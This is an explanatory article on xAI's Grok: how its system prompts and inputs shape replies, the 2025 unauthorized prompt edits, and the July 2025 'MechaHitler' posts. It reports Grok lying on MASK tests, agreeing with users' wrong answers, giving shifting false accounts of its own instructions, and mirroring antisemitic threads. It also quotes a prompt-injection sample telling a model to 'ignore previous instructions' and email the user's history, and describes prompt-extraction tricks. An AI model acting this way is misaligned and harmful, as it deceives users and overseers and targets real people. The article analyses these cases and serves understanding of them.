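# Grok's published system prompts and the identities it took from its developer, its users and the web

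## How a Grok reply is produced

Grok is the chatbot of xAI, an artificial intelligence company that Elon Musk founded in March 2023. It runs on a series of language models, also called Grok, and people use it through its website, phone apps and X, the social network that xAI owns. In 2025 Grok drew attention for what it wrote about itself and its maker. On 8 July it called itself "MechaHitler" in public replies on X. Grok 4, the model that xAI launched a day later, searched for Musk's opinions when users asked for its own. In November Grok praised Musk heavily and ranked him as the top human in the world.

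In May of that year xAI had begun publishing many of the standing instructions it gives Grok. Most developers keep theirs confidential, as Neumann, Pi and Singh note in *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026), a study of such instructions and users' views of them. Outsiders can therefore compare Grok's instructions with its behaviour more closely than they can for most chatbots, if they know what else goes into a reply.

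### From the trained model to the answer

A language model is a program that takes in text and computes which word fragment is likely to come next. The software appends a fragment, feeds the longer text back in, and repeats until the answer is complete. The reply depends on the model's training, the text it receives, and some randomness in the choice of fragments.

In pre-training, the model learns to predict text. For Grok 4, that text came from the public internet, outside suppliers, users, contractors and xAI itself, according to xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025). A model with only pre-training can continue almost any document in almost any voice. Post-training then makes it behave as an assistant with a certain character. For Grok 4, xAI used supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers, and reinforcement learning, in which it produces its own answers and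 training strengthens whatever led to the ones that scored well. The scores came from human ratings, tasks with checkable solutions and other models acting as graders. A model's persona is the character it presents in its answers, including its name, tone, opinions and account of itself.

Training sets the model's parameters, billions of numbers that stay fixed while people use it. Anything specific to one reply has to reach the model as text. Suppose that someone on X posts a claim about a football match, two others joke about it, and a fourth person tags @grok and asks whether the claim is true. The software starts with the system prompt, in which the developer tells the model who it is and how to behave. It then adds the thread, with the claim, the jokes and the question. In a private chat, it adds the earlier messages of the conversation instead. The model may then write a search request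 instead of an answer. The software runs the search and adds the results to the text, and the model continues, perhaps with another search, until it writes the reply that appears on X.

Many recent models also write working notes before they answer. These notes become part of the text the model is continuing, so they affect the answer. The notes and searches that a user can see make up the reasoning trace, which in the Grok app may be a summary of something longer. When xAI added an instruction to be honest to Grok 4's system prompt, the model sometimes mentioned acting honestly in its traces, which xAI took as a sign that it was explicitly adjusting its behaviour. Some replies have no trace. For example, xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) describes a Thinking version that reasons first and a Non-Thinking version that responds directly. A trace is good evidence of which searches the model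 ran, but weaker evidence of why, because the model also generated the explanation in the notes.

### One sequence of text

The model receives all of this as a single sequence. Markers show where the system prompt ends and where a user's message begins, but the model processes every part in the same way, and any part can affect which words it produces next.

Developers train models to give the system message the most weight, the user's message less, and the output of tools such as search the least. Neumann and colleagues reprint an example in which the system message tells a chatbot that it can search the web, and a user asks whether the Philadelphia 76ers won last night. The model runs a search and gets two results. One gives the score, 121 to 105, and the other contains an instruction to ignore previous instructions and email the user's conversation history to an attacker. A model that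 follows the intended ranking reports the score and ignores the instruction in the search result.

The model learned this ranking but can fail to follow it. xAI acknowledges in the Grok 4 card that earlier Grok models were susceptible to "hijacking via injected instructions". It tested Grok 4, with added safeguards in the system prompt, on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which malicious tools and users try to divert a model from its assigned task to something like sending out private data. The attacks succeeded 2 percent of the time.

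That is a low rate, but AgentDojo only covers text that tries to take over a task. A stranger's post on X can influence a reply much as an instruction does, even if it doesn't order anything. If the posts above the question are all sneering, another sneering post is a likely continuation, and if one of them gives Grok a nickname, the nickname becomes part of the model's input. Post-training and the system prompt steer the reply back toward the intended persona, but how well they do so can vary by model and prompt.

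### The reply bot, the app and the programming interface

The X reply bot is the @grok account, which answers in public when users tag it in a thread. The Grok app is the private chat assistant on grok.com, on phones and inside X. Software developers have a further route, the application programming interface or API, through which their own programs send text to the model and receive its answers. (Grok Bot, a team of software agents that the company released in August 2026, is a separate product from the reply bot, despite the name.)

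The same model can run under a different system prompt in each of these places. On the software site GitHub, xAI describes its public collection as prompts for "our Grok chat assistant and the `@grok` bot on X". Users of the web app cannot replace the system prompt, but API customers can supply their own. In its *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), which covers a cheaper and faster variant of Grok 4, xAI says it still adds a fixed prefix to the API's system prompt to remind the model of its safety policy.

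The same model can score differently through the web app and the API. In xAI's tests, Grok 4 scored 71 percent on a virology troubleshooting exam through the web app and 60 percent through the API, while on two other biology tests the gap was 3 points or less. xAI offers no explanation. The prompt or a difference in the available tools might account for the virology gap.

Sometimes the model is different too. *Grok 4.5 enters private testing at SpaceX, Tesla* (IANS, 2026) reported that in June 2026 a model with 0.5 trillion parameters, "v8-small", was handling Grok's work on X. The model under Grok 4.5, which Musk's companies were then testing, was about three times that size. So when the reply bot and the app answer the same question differently, the cause could be the prompt, the surrounding thread or the model, and readers can seldom tell which from a screenshot alone.

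### What xAI can change in minutes and what needs training

A system prompt is a text file written in ordinary language. A developer can edit a line, and the next reply uses the new version. To show how quickly prompts can change, Neumann and colleagues reproduce lines that xAI removed from or added to one of Grok's prompts on 9, 12 and 15 July 2025.

Changing the model takes far longer. Musk said on 10 November 2026 that Grok 4.8 had finished pre-training and entered reinforcement learning, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Says Grok 4.8 Enters Reinforcement Learning Before Limited Rollout* (2026). Four weeks later, several versions were still in beta testing, the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reported in *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026). The engineers had also rewritten the software that trains and runs the model, which accounted for part of the wait.

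A developer can often pursue the same aim through the system prompt or through training, and xAI has tried both for honesty. Grok 4's main safeguard against lying was an instruction in its system prompt. For Grok 4.1, xAI trained the model to be honest. It tested both models with MASK, a set of 1,000 questions. The tester first puts the model in a scenario that gives it a reason to lie, then uses an independent scenario to find out what the model believes. An answer counts as a lie if the model's beliefs are consistent and the answer contradicts them. Grok 4 lied on 43 percent of the questions, the Thinking version of Grok 4.1 on 49 percent, and the Non-Thinking version on 46 percent.

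Sycophancy also got worse from Grok 4 to Grok 4.1. In the test xAI used, a user asks a factual question and suggests a wrong answer, and a sycophantic model goes along with it. Grok 4 scored 0.07, where lower is better, and the two versions of Grok 4.1 scored 0.19 and 0.23, although xAI had also trained against sycophancy. xAI reports that the training reduced both problems, but it gives no figures for Grok 4.1 without that training. Grok 4 and Grok 4.1 also differ in other respects, so these scores can't establish whether prompting or training works better. They do give reason to doubt that moving a trait from the prompt into the model makes it secure.

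### The character that xAI announced

xAI introduced Grok on 3 November 2023 with a short sketch of its character. The model was *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, Douglas Adams's comic science fiction series, whose title refers to a chatty electronic guidebook. In xAI's *Announcing Grok* (2023), the company promised "a bit of wit" and "a rebellious streak", and told people who hate humour not to use it. Grok would answer "spicy questions" that most other AI systems reject, and it would have live knowledge of the world through X. The company also wanted its tools to be useful to people of all political views. It called the product a very early beta, the best it could do with two months of training.

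In a television interview in April 2023, before Grok had its name, Musk talked about building a "maximum truth-seeking AI" that would try to understand the nature of the universe. *Scoop* (Axios, 2026) reports that when Grok 4.5 came out in July 2026, he still called it "maximally truth-seeking" compared with its competitors. By then, though, the company was pitching the model more for coding and office work than for chat.

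The announcement sets Grok's tone and its willingness to answer questions. It contains no opinions for Grok and no guidance on how to answer when someone asks who it is or whether it agrees with its owner. "Truth-seeking" describes how to form opinions without specifying which ones.

A persona's specification is everything its developer has settled about it in prompts, written principles and training. A specification is thin if it settles little about identity and values. The 2023 announcement would be a very thin specification on its own, but it was a product launch, and xAI may have settled a good deal more in post-training, which its model cards describe in only a few sentences.

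A model will usually answer a question even when its specification doesn't supply an answer. The source it uses instead is its fallback. For example, xAI said in a July 2025 statement, which the programmer Simon Willison (2025) quoted on his blog, that Grok 4 had no surname and so searched the internet when users asked for one. A fallback could also be the earlier posts in the thread, the developer's known views, or a character familiar from the pre-training text.

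### Company names and versions

xAI bought X in March 2025, and SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought xAI in February 2026. The business took the name SpaceXAI in July 2026 and became SpaceX Super Intelligence, or SpaceXSI, that October. In SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* the company treats "xAI" and "SpaceXAI" as interchangeable. For the events of 2025, xAI is the name it used at the time.

Grok has gone through more than a dozen versions, and four of them matter most here.

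| Version | Release | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | 17 February 2025 | xAI's newest release when it began publishing prompts in May 2025, and still so on the day of the MechaHitler replies |
| Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | Could reason and search before answering; looked up Musk's opinions |
| Grok 4.1 | 17 November 2025 | Came in Thinking and Non-Thinking versions; the flattery of Musk dates from about the time of its release |
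| Grok 4.7 | 21 September 2026 | The current general release in early December 2026, with Grok 4.8 still in testing |

Grok 4 and the MechaHitler replies are easy to confuse because they came a day apart. Axios noted in *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"* (2025) that Musk and his team did not mention the replies during their hour-long demonstration of the new model.

Grok 4.7 has a larger base model than its predecessor and went through a longer run of reinforcement learning on harder tasks, according to SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026). *Introducing Grok 4.6* (2026) says the company used Grok 4.5 to regenerate the example answers for Grok 4.6's supervised fine-tuning, then filtered out the problematic ones with automated checks. An older Grok's habits can therefore reach a newer one unless the filter removes them.

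## What xAI published and what the prompts say Grok is

xAI started publishing Grok's system prompts after two scandals, each over something that an employee had reportedly added to one of them. The first addition shielded Musk from criticism. The second concerned South Africa, the country Musk comes from and whose government he often attacks.

### The February line about Musk and Trump

Within days of its release in February 2025, Grok 3 put Donald Trump first when users asked who in the United States deserved the death penalty. In other conversations it called Musk the biggest spreader of misinformation. According to The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025), xAI added a line to the system prompt that stopped Grok from commenting on death penalty cases, and it promised a permanent fix once it had found the cause.

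Then an X user known as Wyatt Walls posted screenshots of the prompt, and VentureBeat's *xAI's new Grok 3 model criticized for blocking sources* reproduced them. The prompt included an instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Articles critical of the two men could still appear in Grok's search results, but the model was supposed to disregard them. The instruction did not change the trained model. When Walls briefly got Grok 3 to disregard the instruction, the model immediately went back to insulting both men over what they post.

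Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, confirmed that the line was real. Nolan (2025) reported in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* that Babuschkin said an employee had added it without asking anyone. He said the employee had come from OpenAI and hadn't yet absorbed xAI's culture, and that the company removed the line as soon as users pointed it out. He also said Musk wasn't involved, but his word is the only evidence for this. The Decoder reported that reviewers had missed the line before a larger update went out, which, if true, means the employee wasn't the only one at fault.

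Babuschkin treated the affair as an argument for openness because users had caught the line by reading the prompt. The Decoder pointed out that the same prompt told Grok never to display it. Babuschkin replied that the rule was only meant to keep Grok from reciting its instructions in ordinary answers. The version xAI published in May fits his explanation because it tells Grok not to mention the instructions "unless the user explicitly asks for them".

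In April The Decoder noticed that Grok had stopped naming Musk and Trump when asked who spread the most misinformation on X. Grok 2 and Grok 3 both called the question hard to settle, however the reporter phrased it, and the outlet took that consistency as a sign that the change was deliberate. The prompts xAI published five weeks later contain no line about Musk, misinformation or the death penalty. If the change was deliberate, xAI may have made it in training, in a prompt line it dropped before May, or in text it never published.

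### The "white genocide" replies of 14 May

On 14 May 2025 a baseball fan account tagged @grok under a video of a home run and asked for the batter's season statistics. Four minutes later the X reply bot posted an answer that turned to South African farm attacks, the anti-apartheid song "Kill the Boer" and claims of a "white genocide". NZCity's *For hours, chatbot Grok wanted to talk about a 'white genocide'* (2025), a report from the Australian broadcaster ABC, lists similar replies under a photo from a dog show and a selfie of a new haircut. CNBC got similar answers when it used several of its own accounts, according to NBC DFW's *Musk's Grok AI chatbot says it ‘appears that I was instructed'*, so the circulating screenshots were real.

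The claim is that there is a plot to exterminate white South Africans, especially farmers. *Elon Musk’s AI says it was ‘instructed by my creators at xAI’* (Nolan and Smith, 2025) explains that police data suggest farm attacks affect all racial groups and that most are robberies. In the days before the replies, the Trump administration brought a first group of white South Africans to the United States as refugees, and Musk was posting more on the subject.

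On the evening of 15 May, xAI announced that somebody had made "an unauthorized modification" to the reply bot's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. xAI said the change directed Grok "to provide a specific response on a political topic", but did not quote the line or name who was responsible. VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* printed the statement in full.

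A change to the system prompt would explain why the replies appeared in unrelated threads. The same prompt accompanies every thread, so a line about South Africa that doesn't specify when to use it is present even when a user asks about baseball. Paul Graham, a co-founder of the start-up investor Y Combinator, had guessed at such a change when he compared the replies to "the sort of buggy behavior you get from a recently applied patch".

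Grok's replies did not consistently follow the instruction it described. It told one user that it had instructions to accept the claims "as real based on the provided facts". But when somebody asked how many times HBO had changed its name, Grok answered and then raised the genocide claim unprompted. It noted that courts and experts attribute the attacks to general crime, and added that it was skeptical of both narratives. Under a post by the Pope, it wrote that courts dismiss the idea as a myth. Without the instruction's wording, nobody outside xAI can tell whether the model's training conflicted with it or whether it was milder than Grok described.

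Grok's accounts of itself kept changing, so they don't settle the matter. On Wednesday it told CNBC's reporters that it appeared to have been instructed to address the topic. By Thursday morning it was answering that it "wasn't programmed to give any answers promoting or endorsing harmful ideologies". The same day it told Nolan and Smith that its creators at xAI had explicitly directed it to treat the genocide as real, and that this instruction "conflicted with my core design". After xAI's statement came out, it blamed "some rogue employee" who had tweaked its prompts without permission.

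A language model keeps no record of how it was set up the day before. While the line was in its prompt, Grok could read and report it, so the Wednesday answers are the most reliable of these. By Thursday the off-topic replies had stopped, and xAI had presumably removed the line. If so, Grok's explanation to Nolan and Smith must have come from search results, the wording of their question, or the model's tendency to produce a plausible story. The "rogue employee" version closely follows xAI's statement, including the claim that the change went against the company's values.

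xAI made three promises. It would publish its Grok system prompts on GitHub, where the public could review every change and comment on it. It would add checks so that employees could no longer alter a prompt without review, since whoever made the May change had got around the existing process. And it would set up a team to watch Grok's answers around the clock.

The review process failed again within days. GitHub lets anyone propose an edit to a public collection of files, called a pull request, which the owner can accept or refuse. A programmer outside xAI proposed telling Grok "to always regard claims of 'white genocide' in South Africa as true". An xAI engineer accepted the edit, and the company reversed it before it could reach X, according to NZCity. The programmer said this proved that the guardrails still did not exist. That would be right if edits on GitHub changed the live bot. If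 the public files were only copies, as later evidence suggests, the engineer's mistake was less dangerous but still showed little care in xAI's reviews.

### Four prompts for four products

The first release, on 16 May 2025, had four files. Volcengine's *Grok 系统提示词最新完整版,Chat、Search、DeepSearch 全功能通通带回家!* (2025), a post on a Chinese cloud company's site for programmers, reproduces all four in English. The files are templates in which xAI's software fills in blanks, such as the date or the user's question, and includes some lines only in certain cases, such as when the memory feature is on.

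| Product | Name and maker | Tone and form | Beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 chat assistant (the Grok app) | Grok 3, built by xAI | The shortest answer that suits the user; any style the user has set | None |
| DeepSearch, which writes long researched answers | Grok 3, "a curious AI built by xAI" | A brief answer, then a very long one; diplomatic to all sides | None, apart from rules on how confident to sound |
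| Explain button, which comments on a post on X | None | Short bullet points in simple sentences | Truthful, objective, ready to challenge "mainstream narratives" |
| X reply bot | Grok; no maker | Up to 750 characters, in the user's language; "balanced and neutral" | Skepticism, truth-seeking, neutrality |

The prompt for the chat assistant reads mostly like a briefing for a customer service agent. It identifies Grok in one sentence: "You are Grok 3 built by xAI." Thirteen lines then cover what to tell users about xAI's products, such as where Grok 3 is available, what a SuperGrok subscription adds, and that the BigBrain mode is not open to the public. Grok should send people who ask about prices to a web page and not make anything up. Other lines list Grok's tools, which let it look at X profiles and posts, read uploaded files, search, edit images and open a panel for charts and simple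 code. If memory is on, Grok must never tell a user that it has forgotten something, presumably because it cannot do so and the user has to delete the chat instead.

In its system prompt, xAI told Grok that Grok 3.5 was not available to anyone and added: "Do not trust any X or web sources that claim otherwise." So by May 2025 the company knew that Grok could pick up false statements about itself from a search, but it did not extend the rule to other facts about Grok until July.

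The chat prompt also tells Grok that its knowledge is "continuously updated" and has no strict cutoff. That is roughly true of the model with its search tool but not of the model alone, so "you" in that sentence seems to mean the product.

Users can supply much of the tone. If a user enters a preferred personality in the settings, the software copies it into the system prompt and adds an instruction to apply it consistently in every reply. The wit and "rebellious streak" that xAI announced in 2023 do not appear in any of the four prompts, so Grok must have picked up any such traits from training or from users' requests.

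### Whose beliefs they are

DeepSearch and the X reply bot both work in two stages. The first searches and analyses, and the second writes the answer from the result. The files xAI published for these two products contain the instructions for the second stage.

The DeepSearch and reply bot prompts describe the first stage's work in opposite ways. In DeepSearch, xAI gives the model a record of the research and tells it that this is "your thought process". In the reply bot, xAI gives the model an analysis of the post, tells it to treat the findings as a preliminary internet search, and warns it, "The results are NOT your beliefs." The model writing the final answer has no way to check either statement. xAI decides for each product which text counts as Grok's own thinking.

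Of the four prompts, only the reply bot's explicitly gives Grok beliefs. In it, xAI tells Grok that it is "extremely skeptical", does not "blindly defer to mainstream authority or media" and holds only to its "core beliefs of truth-seeking and neutrality". Like the "truth-seeking" slogan, these lines supply no actual opinions, and xAI has just told the model that its search results don't count as its own views. That leaves the model to draw opinions from its training and the rest of its input, which on X means other people's posts.

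The rules also conflict. A neutral reader would doubt a newspaper, a government agency and an anonymous account equally, but the prompt singles out mainstream sources for suspicion and has no matching line about fringe ones. The Explain button's prompt may have a similar slant. It calls for "truthful and based insights", and "based" is internet slang that praises someone for stating an unpopular view without apology. But the word may just be a careless way of writing "evidence-based". Volcengine's Chinese translation renders it that way, and the next line of the prompt calls for peer-reviewed research.

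DeepSearch's prompt, by contrast, allows Grok to make absolute statements only if the subject is not sensitive at all and it is completely sure. Otherwise it should use phrases like "research suggests", and its key points should be "diplomatic and empathetic to all sides". So a user who asked Grok the same contested question through both products in May 2025 might well have received a careful, diplomatic answer from DeepSearch and one sceptical of the establishment on X.

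In the days after the South Africa replies, Grok told a user that it was skeptical of the figure of six million Jews murdered in the Holocaust "without primary evidence". Historians have ample evidence for the figure, including German documents and population data from before and after the war. NZCity mentioned this reply alongside the "extremely skeptical" line, which was in the prompt at the time. According to NZCity, xAI attributed the reply to a programming error. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) noted that the company had not clarified whether the 14 May modification was involved. The reply fits the prompt's wording, because Grok described itself with the same adjective and refused to defer to an established source. But this is one reply, and showing that the line caused it would require asking Grok the same question with and without the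 line.

None of the four prompts contains Musk's name, and only DeepSearch's calls Grok an AI. In them, xAI gives no guidance on whether Grok has opinions or feelings, whether it shares its maker's views, or what to do when a user gives it a new name or asks about something it wrote earlier. The reply bot answers strangers in the middle of arguments, but its prompt has no instructions for hostile threads. The prompts therefore specify little about who Grok is, though xAI may have settled more in post-training.

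### How far the published prompts match the live ones

Some independent evidence suggests that the first files were genuine. *Grok 3 System Prompt* (2025), a page in a collection of leaked prompts, contains text that a user extracted from Grok on 4 May, twelve days before xAI published any prompts. Its opening matches the official file line for line, except that it lacks the lines about memory. The official template includes those lines only when memory is switched on, so this difference would be expected from an account without the feature.

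The files were incomplete from the start, however. The chat template has a blank labelled "dynamic prompt", where xAI's software can insert further instructions, but the template doesn't indicate what they might be. The Explain button's prompt refers Grok to a citation guide "as previously instructed", so there is an earlier instruction that isn't in the file. None of the four files contains the instructions for the first stage of DeepSearch or of the reply bot, where Grok decides what to search for and how to read a post.

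A worse gap came to light in July 2025. After the MechaHitler replies, Willison identified two lines in the published prompts as the likely cause. Two days later xAI blamed a different set of lines. *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* (Willison, 2025) points out that one of these lines appears nowhere in the history of the published prompts, and Willison (2026) notes that the set as a whole does not appear there either. So for a time the reply bot ran on instructions that the public could not see, two months after xAI had promised that people could review every change. Willison concluded that xAI was updating the repository by hand, and urged the company to publish each new prompt there automatically when it went live.

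xAI very probably used any line that appears in its prompt repository, but a line's absence is weak evidence that xAI didn't use it, at least for the reply bot.

Around the same time, xAI seemed to be hiding a prompt altogether. An anonymous user of Grok 4 Heavy, the version of Grok 4 that thinks longest, which cost $300 a month at the time, asked to see its system prompt and got a message saying the prompt could not be shown. The user asked whether the prompt contained an instruction to keep it secret, and Grok answered yes. Secrecy would have been a reversal for xAI, since Babuschkin had written in February that users "should be able to see what it is we're asking Grok to do". Willison noticed that the post had since disappeared.

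A display fault explains the evidence at least as well as a policy of secrecy does. The prompt seems to contain formatting tags that the Grok app failed to display, and the text appeared when another user asked Grok 4 Heavy to write the tags with underscores instead. Willison also noted that Heavy might have searched the web and found the ordinary Grok 4 prompt, in which case the text wasn't its own. The "yes" is weak evidence in any of these cases, because the user had put the explanation into the question and Grok only had to agree.

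Even a complete set of prompts would not show how Grok was trained. Andrew Berry, of the University of Technology Sydney's Human Technology Institute, welcomed the publication but told ABC that it only scratched the surface. He wanted companies to describe which data they filter out and which sources they weight more heavily. In *We're all trying to find the guy who did this*, DiResta asked developers to disclose when they have manually adjusted a model in response to the news. She said that publishing the prompts could be a positive step, or could be "transparency theater" that would end once it embarrassed Musk.

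### xAI beside other developers, and the repository since 2025

xAI was still more open than most AI developers. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, compared eight developers and found that only xAI and Anthropic published the system prompts of their leading models. Anthropic had started doing so in August 2024, nine months before xAI, although its published prompts leave out tool descriptions. Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts* was therefore wrong to call xAI the first frontier company to publish its prompts.

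The Institute credits xAI with regularly releasing the full text of its prompts, which is too generous given what Willison found in July. It also dates the first of the two unauthorized changes to February 2024 instead of February 2025. Nolan's article appeared on 24 February 2025, The Decoder's updates run from 22 to 24 February 2025, and the prompt belonged to Grok 3, which did not exist in February 2024.

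At the time of the Institute's assessment, the repository held prompts for Grok 4 on grok.com and X, Grok 3, the Explain button and the reply bot, and the prefix that xAI adds to prompts from API customers. xAI had also posted its July fixes there. But the updates were already irregular. A capture of xAI's GitHub page from that autumn, made no earlier than 24 October, shows that the last change was on 2 September, although Grok 4 Fast had come out in between.

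xAI updated the repository again on 18 November 2025, the day after it released Grok 4.1, and then apparently stopped. In late September 2026 xAI's page still gave that date. By then the company had brought out Grok 4.20, which Google Cloud's *Grok 4.20* lists with a release date of 14 April 2026, then Grok 4.5, and then Grok 4.6, which SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026) covered in August. Grok 4.7 followed in September. The repository can't hold a prompt written for any of them. Some of the old text may still be in use, but nothing on GitHub would show it.

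The public kept commenting on the repository between the two captures. Open complaints and suggestions rose from 46 to 66, and proposed edits awaiting a decision rose from 25 to 27. xAI was still updating other projects on GitHub in September 2026.

xAI also published the system prompts of Grok Build, its coding agent. In July 2026, users discovered that the agent could upload the whole folder it was working in to xAI's storage, and one reported that it had uploaded their passwords and private keys. xAI switched the feature off and released all the agent's code on GitHub, including the system prompts. Willison noticed that one of these prompts, for the helper agents that Grok Build starts, instructs the model not to reveal the prompt's contents to the user.

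To see a recent prompt for the chatbot itself, people again have to get the model to recite it, as they did in February 2025. *System Prompts Leaks*, a volunteer-run collection, has prompts for what it calls Grok 4.2, with variations for different personalities. As with the prompt from Grok 4 Heavy, it is uncertain whether such texts are genuine, because a model that can search may repeat a prompt it found online instead of the one it is running on.

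## How instructions to the X reply bot led to the MechaHitler replies

For much of 8 July 2025, the X reply bot posted antisemitic remarks, praise for Hitler and violent sexual fantasies about real people. xAI switched the bot off that afternoon and later that week blamed a software change that had put old instructions back into its prompt. This explanation is more detailed than anything the company released about the February and May changes. It accounts for much of what happened but leaves open how much the model itself contributed.

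### From Musk's complaints to the apology

In June 2025 Musk was unhappy with Grok's politics. He accused it of "parroting legacy media" and promised to fix it. On 21 June, according to Czopek's *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (2025), he asked X users for statements that were "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true", which xAI would use to train Grok. Many of the replies were false. Some users denied that second-hand smoke exists, and others blamed Covid vaccines for millions of unexplained deaths. Musk also said that month that xAI would have Grok rewrite "the entire corpus of human knowledge" and then retrain on the result, as Read recalls in *Will the real MechaHitler please stand up?*

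On Friday 4 July Musk announced that xAI had "improved @Grok significantly". xAI then added an instruction about "politically incorrect" claims to the reply bot's public prompt, probably on Sunday 6 July. The Verge gives that date, and The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* has the instruction in place by then. Lucas Hansen of CivAI, a non-profit that explains AI risks to the public, instead dated the change to Monday 7 July in *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025).

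Most of the times below come from xAI's statement. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* quotes much of it, and a Dutch web page, *Groks instructies*, reproduces more of it. Czopek gives the times of the two posts Grok's account made on the afternoon of 8 July.

| Pacific time | Event |
|---|---|
| Monday 7 July, about 11 pm | A software update restores old instructions to the bot's prompt |
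| Tuesday 8 July, morning | xAI staff notice bad replies and start to investigate |
| About 3 pm | The bot calls its posts "an unacceptable error from an earlier model iteration" |
| About 3:13 pm | xAI disables the bot |
| About 4 pm | Grok's account says that xAI is removing posts and has acted to ban hate speech |
| Late on Tuesday | xAI deletes the "politically incorrect" line from the public prompt |
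| Wednesday 9 July | Musk calls Grok "too compliant"; xAI launches Grok 4 |
| Friday 11 July, late at night | xAI apologises and explains (already 12 July further east) |

The old instructions were live for about 16 hours. In May xAI had promised that a team would monitor Grok's answers around the clock. But by its own account, staff didn't notice the problem until the morning, and the bot kept posting until mid-afternoon. It repeated one neo-Nazi trope more than 100 times within an hour, according to the *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), which fourteen senators and two representatives sent to Musk on 21 July.

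If xAI's explanation is right, the bot was wrong at 3 pm when it blamed "an earlier model iteration", because the model had not changed and the instructions were still in the prompt. The apology also came from Grok's account, but TechCrunch's *xAI and Grok apologize for 'horrific behavior'* (2025) judged it to be an official company statement, not text the model had generated.

### What the bot posted

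The best-known thread started when a troll account under the name Cindy Steinberg called the children who had died in a flood at a Christian summer camp in Texas "future fascists". Newser's *Musk's Chatbot Begins Calling Itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reports that other users joined in with antisemitic abuse, which Grok apparently picked up.

PinkNews' *Musk's AI firm forced to delete chatbot posts* (2025) reports that a user asked Grok to identify the person in a screenshot. Grok named Steinberg and remarked on the surname: "Every damn time, as they say." Antisemites use the phrase when somebody with a Jewish name is in the news. When a user asked what it meant, Grok replied that people with such names keep turning up in far-left activism, according to Carscoops. Another user asked which 20th-century figure would be best suited to deal with the problem. Grok chose Hitler, and when somebody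 asked why he would be effective, it described camps and mass round-ups with approval. Grok corrected itself after the Steinberg account turned out to be fake.

In other threads, neo-Nazi accounts goaded Grok into recommending a second Holocaust, and users got it to write violent rape narratives, according to Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). Grok also made offensive remarks about the Polish prime minister, Donald Tusk, and insulted the Turkish president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan. Poland reported xAI to the European Commission, and Turkey blocked Grok, its first ban on an AI product, as PC Gamer's *Elon Musk claims Grok was manipulated into praising Hitler* reports. If those posts fall within the 16 hours, they suggest that Grok took its targets from whatever argument it had joined, since a bot with one fixed ideology would more likely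 have attacked the same people everywhere.

People shared the worst replies, so the screenshots are weak evidence of how Grok answered on average. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, adds in *No Grok No* that users can hide instructions in a message so that they don't appear in a screenshot. He still thought the replies were extremely bad, and xAI never disputed that its bot had written them.

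### The instructions that came back

On the night of 7 July, xAI changed part of the software that assembles the prompt for the bot's model. The new version unexpectedly appended a block of instructions that xAI had retired but not deleted from its code.

Some news reports got this slightly wrong. *xAI apologizes for Grok's offensive posts* (2025), an AFP story published by ARY News, said the update was intended to make Grok more human. In its statement, xAI did not give the purpose of the update, and it described the return of the old instructions as accidental.

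The retired block contained eleven instructions. Several were harmless, such as those telling Grok to answer in the language of the post, admit when it was guessing, and never promise users that it would take an action. Others gave Grok a character, telling it that it was "maximally based" and could make jokes. The line that called Grok "extremely skeptical" had been in the reply bot's public prompt since May, so part of the block was already public.

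To find the cause, xAI ran what engineers call ablations. They take out one part of a system, run it again on the same input, and see whether the fault disappears. Here that meant giving the bot prompts with different instructions missing. xAI reported that three lines were responsible:

- Grok tells it like it is and does not mind offending "people who are politically correct".
- Grok should take in a post's "tone, context and language" and mirror them in its reply.
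- Grok should answer "just like a human" and "keep it engaging", without repeating what the original post contains.

According to xAI, these lines led Grok to ignore its core values in order to be engaging, and to reinforce any leanings users had already shown in the thread, including hate speech. The company said the second line in particular made Grok prioritize earlier posts over answering responsibly or refusing.

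xAI also replayed the threads that had set off the bad replies, after deleting the whole block, and says the problem was gone. It gave no numbers for any of these tests. Nobody outside the company knows how many threads it tried, how often Grok misbehaved in each condition, or whether any one of the three lines was enough without the others.

### How the lines worked in the Steinberg thread

xAI did not publish the replies from its tests either, so what each line did in a particular thread is a matter of inference. In the Steinberg thread, the first request was innocent. Somebody wanted to know who a person was. A normal answer would name the account, summarise what it had posted and perhaps warn that it looked like a troll.

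The line about telling it like it is makes a blunter answer likely. It also removes a reason to leave out an ethnic jibe, because Grok has been told not to mind offending the people who would object. But the line doesn't single out any group, so in reply to a post about football it might have led to nothing worse than a rude joke.

Grok took its target from the thread because of the instruction to reflect tone and context. Whoever wrote it probably wanted Grok to be casual with casual users and serious with serious ones, but the wording does not separate the style of a post from the opinions in it. In a thread full of rage at a woman with a Jewish surname, a model following that instruction can easily reflect the antisemitism too.

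The third line ruled out a dry summary, because Grok had to sound human and add something that the original post didn't contain. The humans in its input were the ones abusing Steinberg, so a knowing remark about her surname would sound like them, add something new and engage that audience. Some of the lines that xAI did not blame may also have contributed. One told Grok to avoid obvious reactions, one told it to mention any relevant backstory, and another forbade links and citations, so Grok could generalise about Jewish activists without giving a source.

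From then on the bot's own post was part of the thread. When a user asked what Grok had meant by the surname, the model's input contained a hint posted under Grok's name and a request to explain it. An explanation is a more natural continuation of that text than a retraction. The next user asked who could deal with "this problem", meaning the one Grok had described in its previous answer. Mowshowitz describes the general process, in which a model that has produced a certain kind of text goes on to predict what the sort of writer who produces it would say next. Researchers have since studied this tendency in laboratory work on personas.

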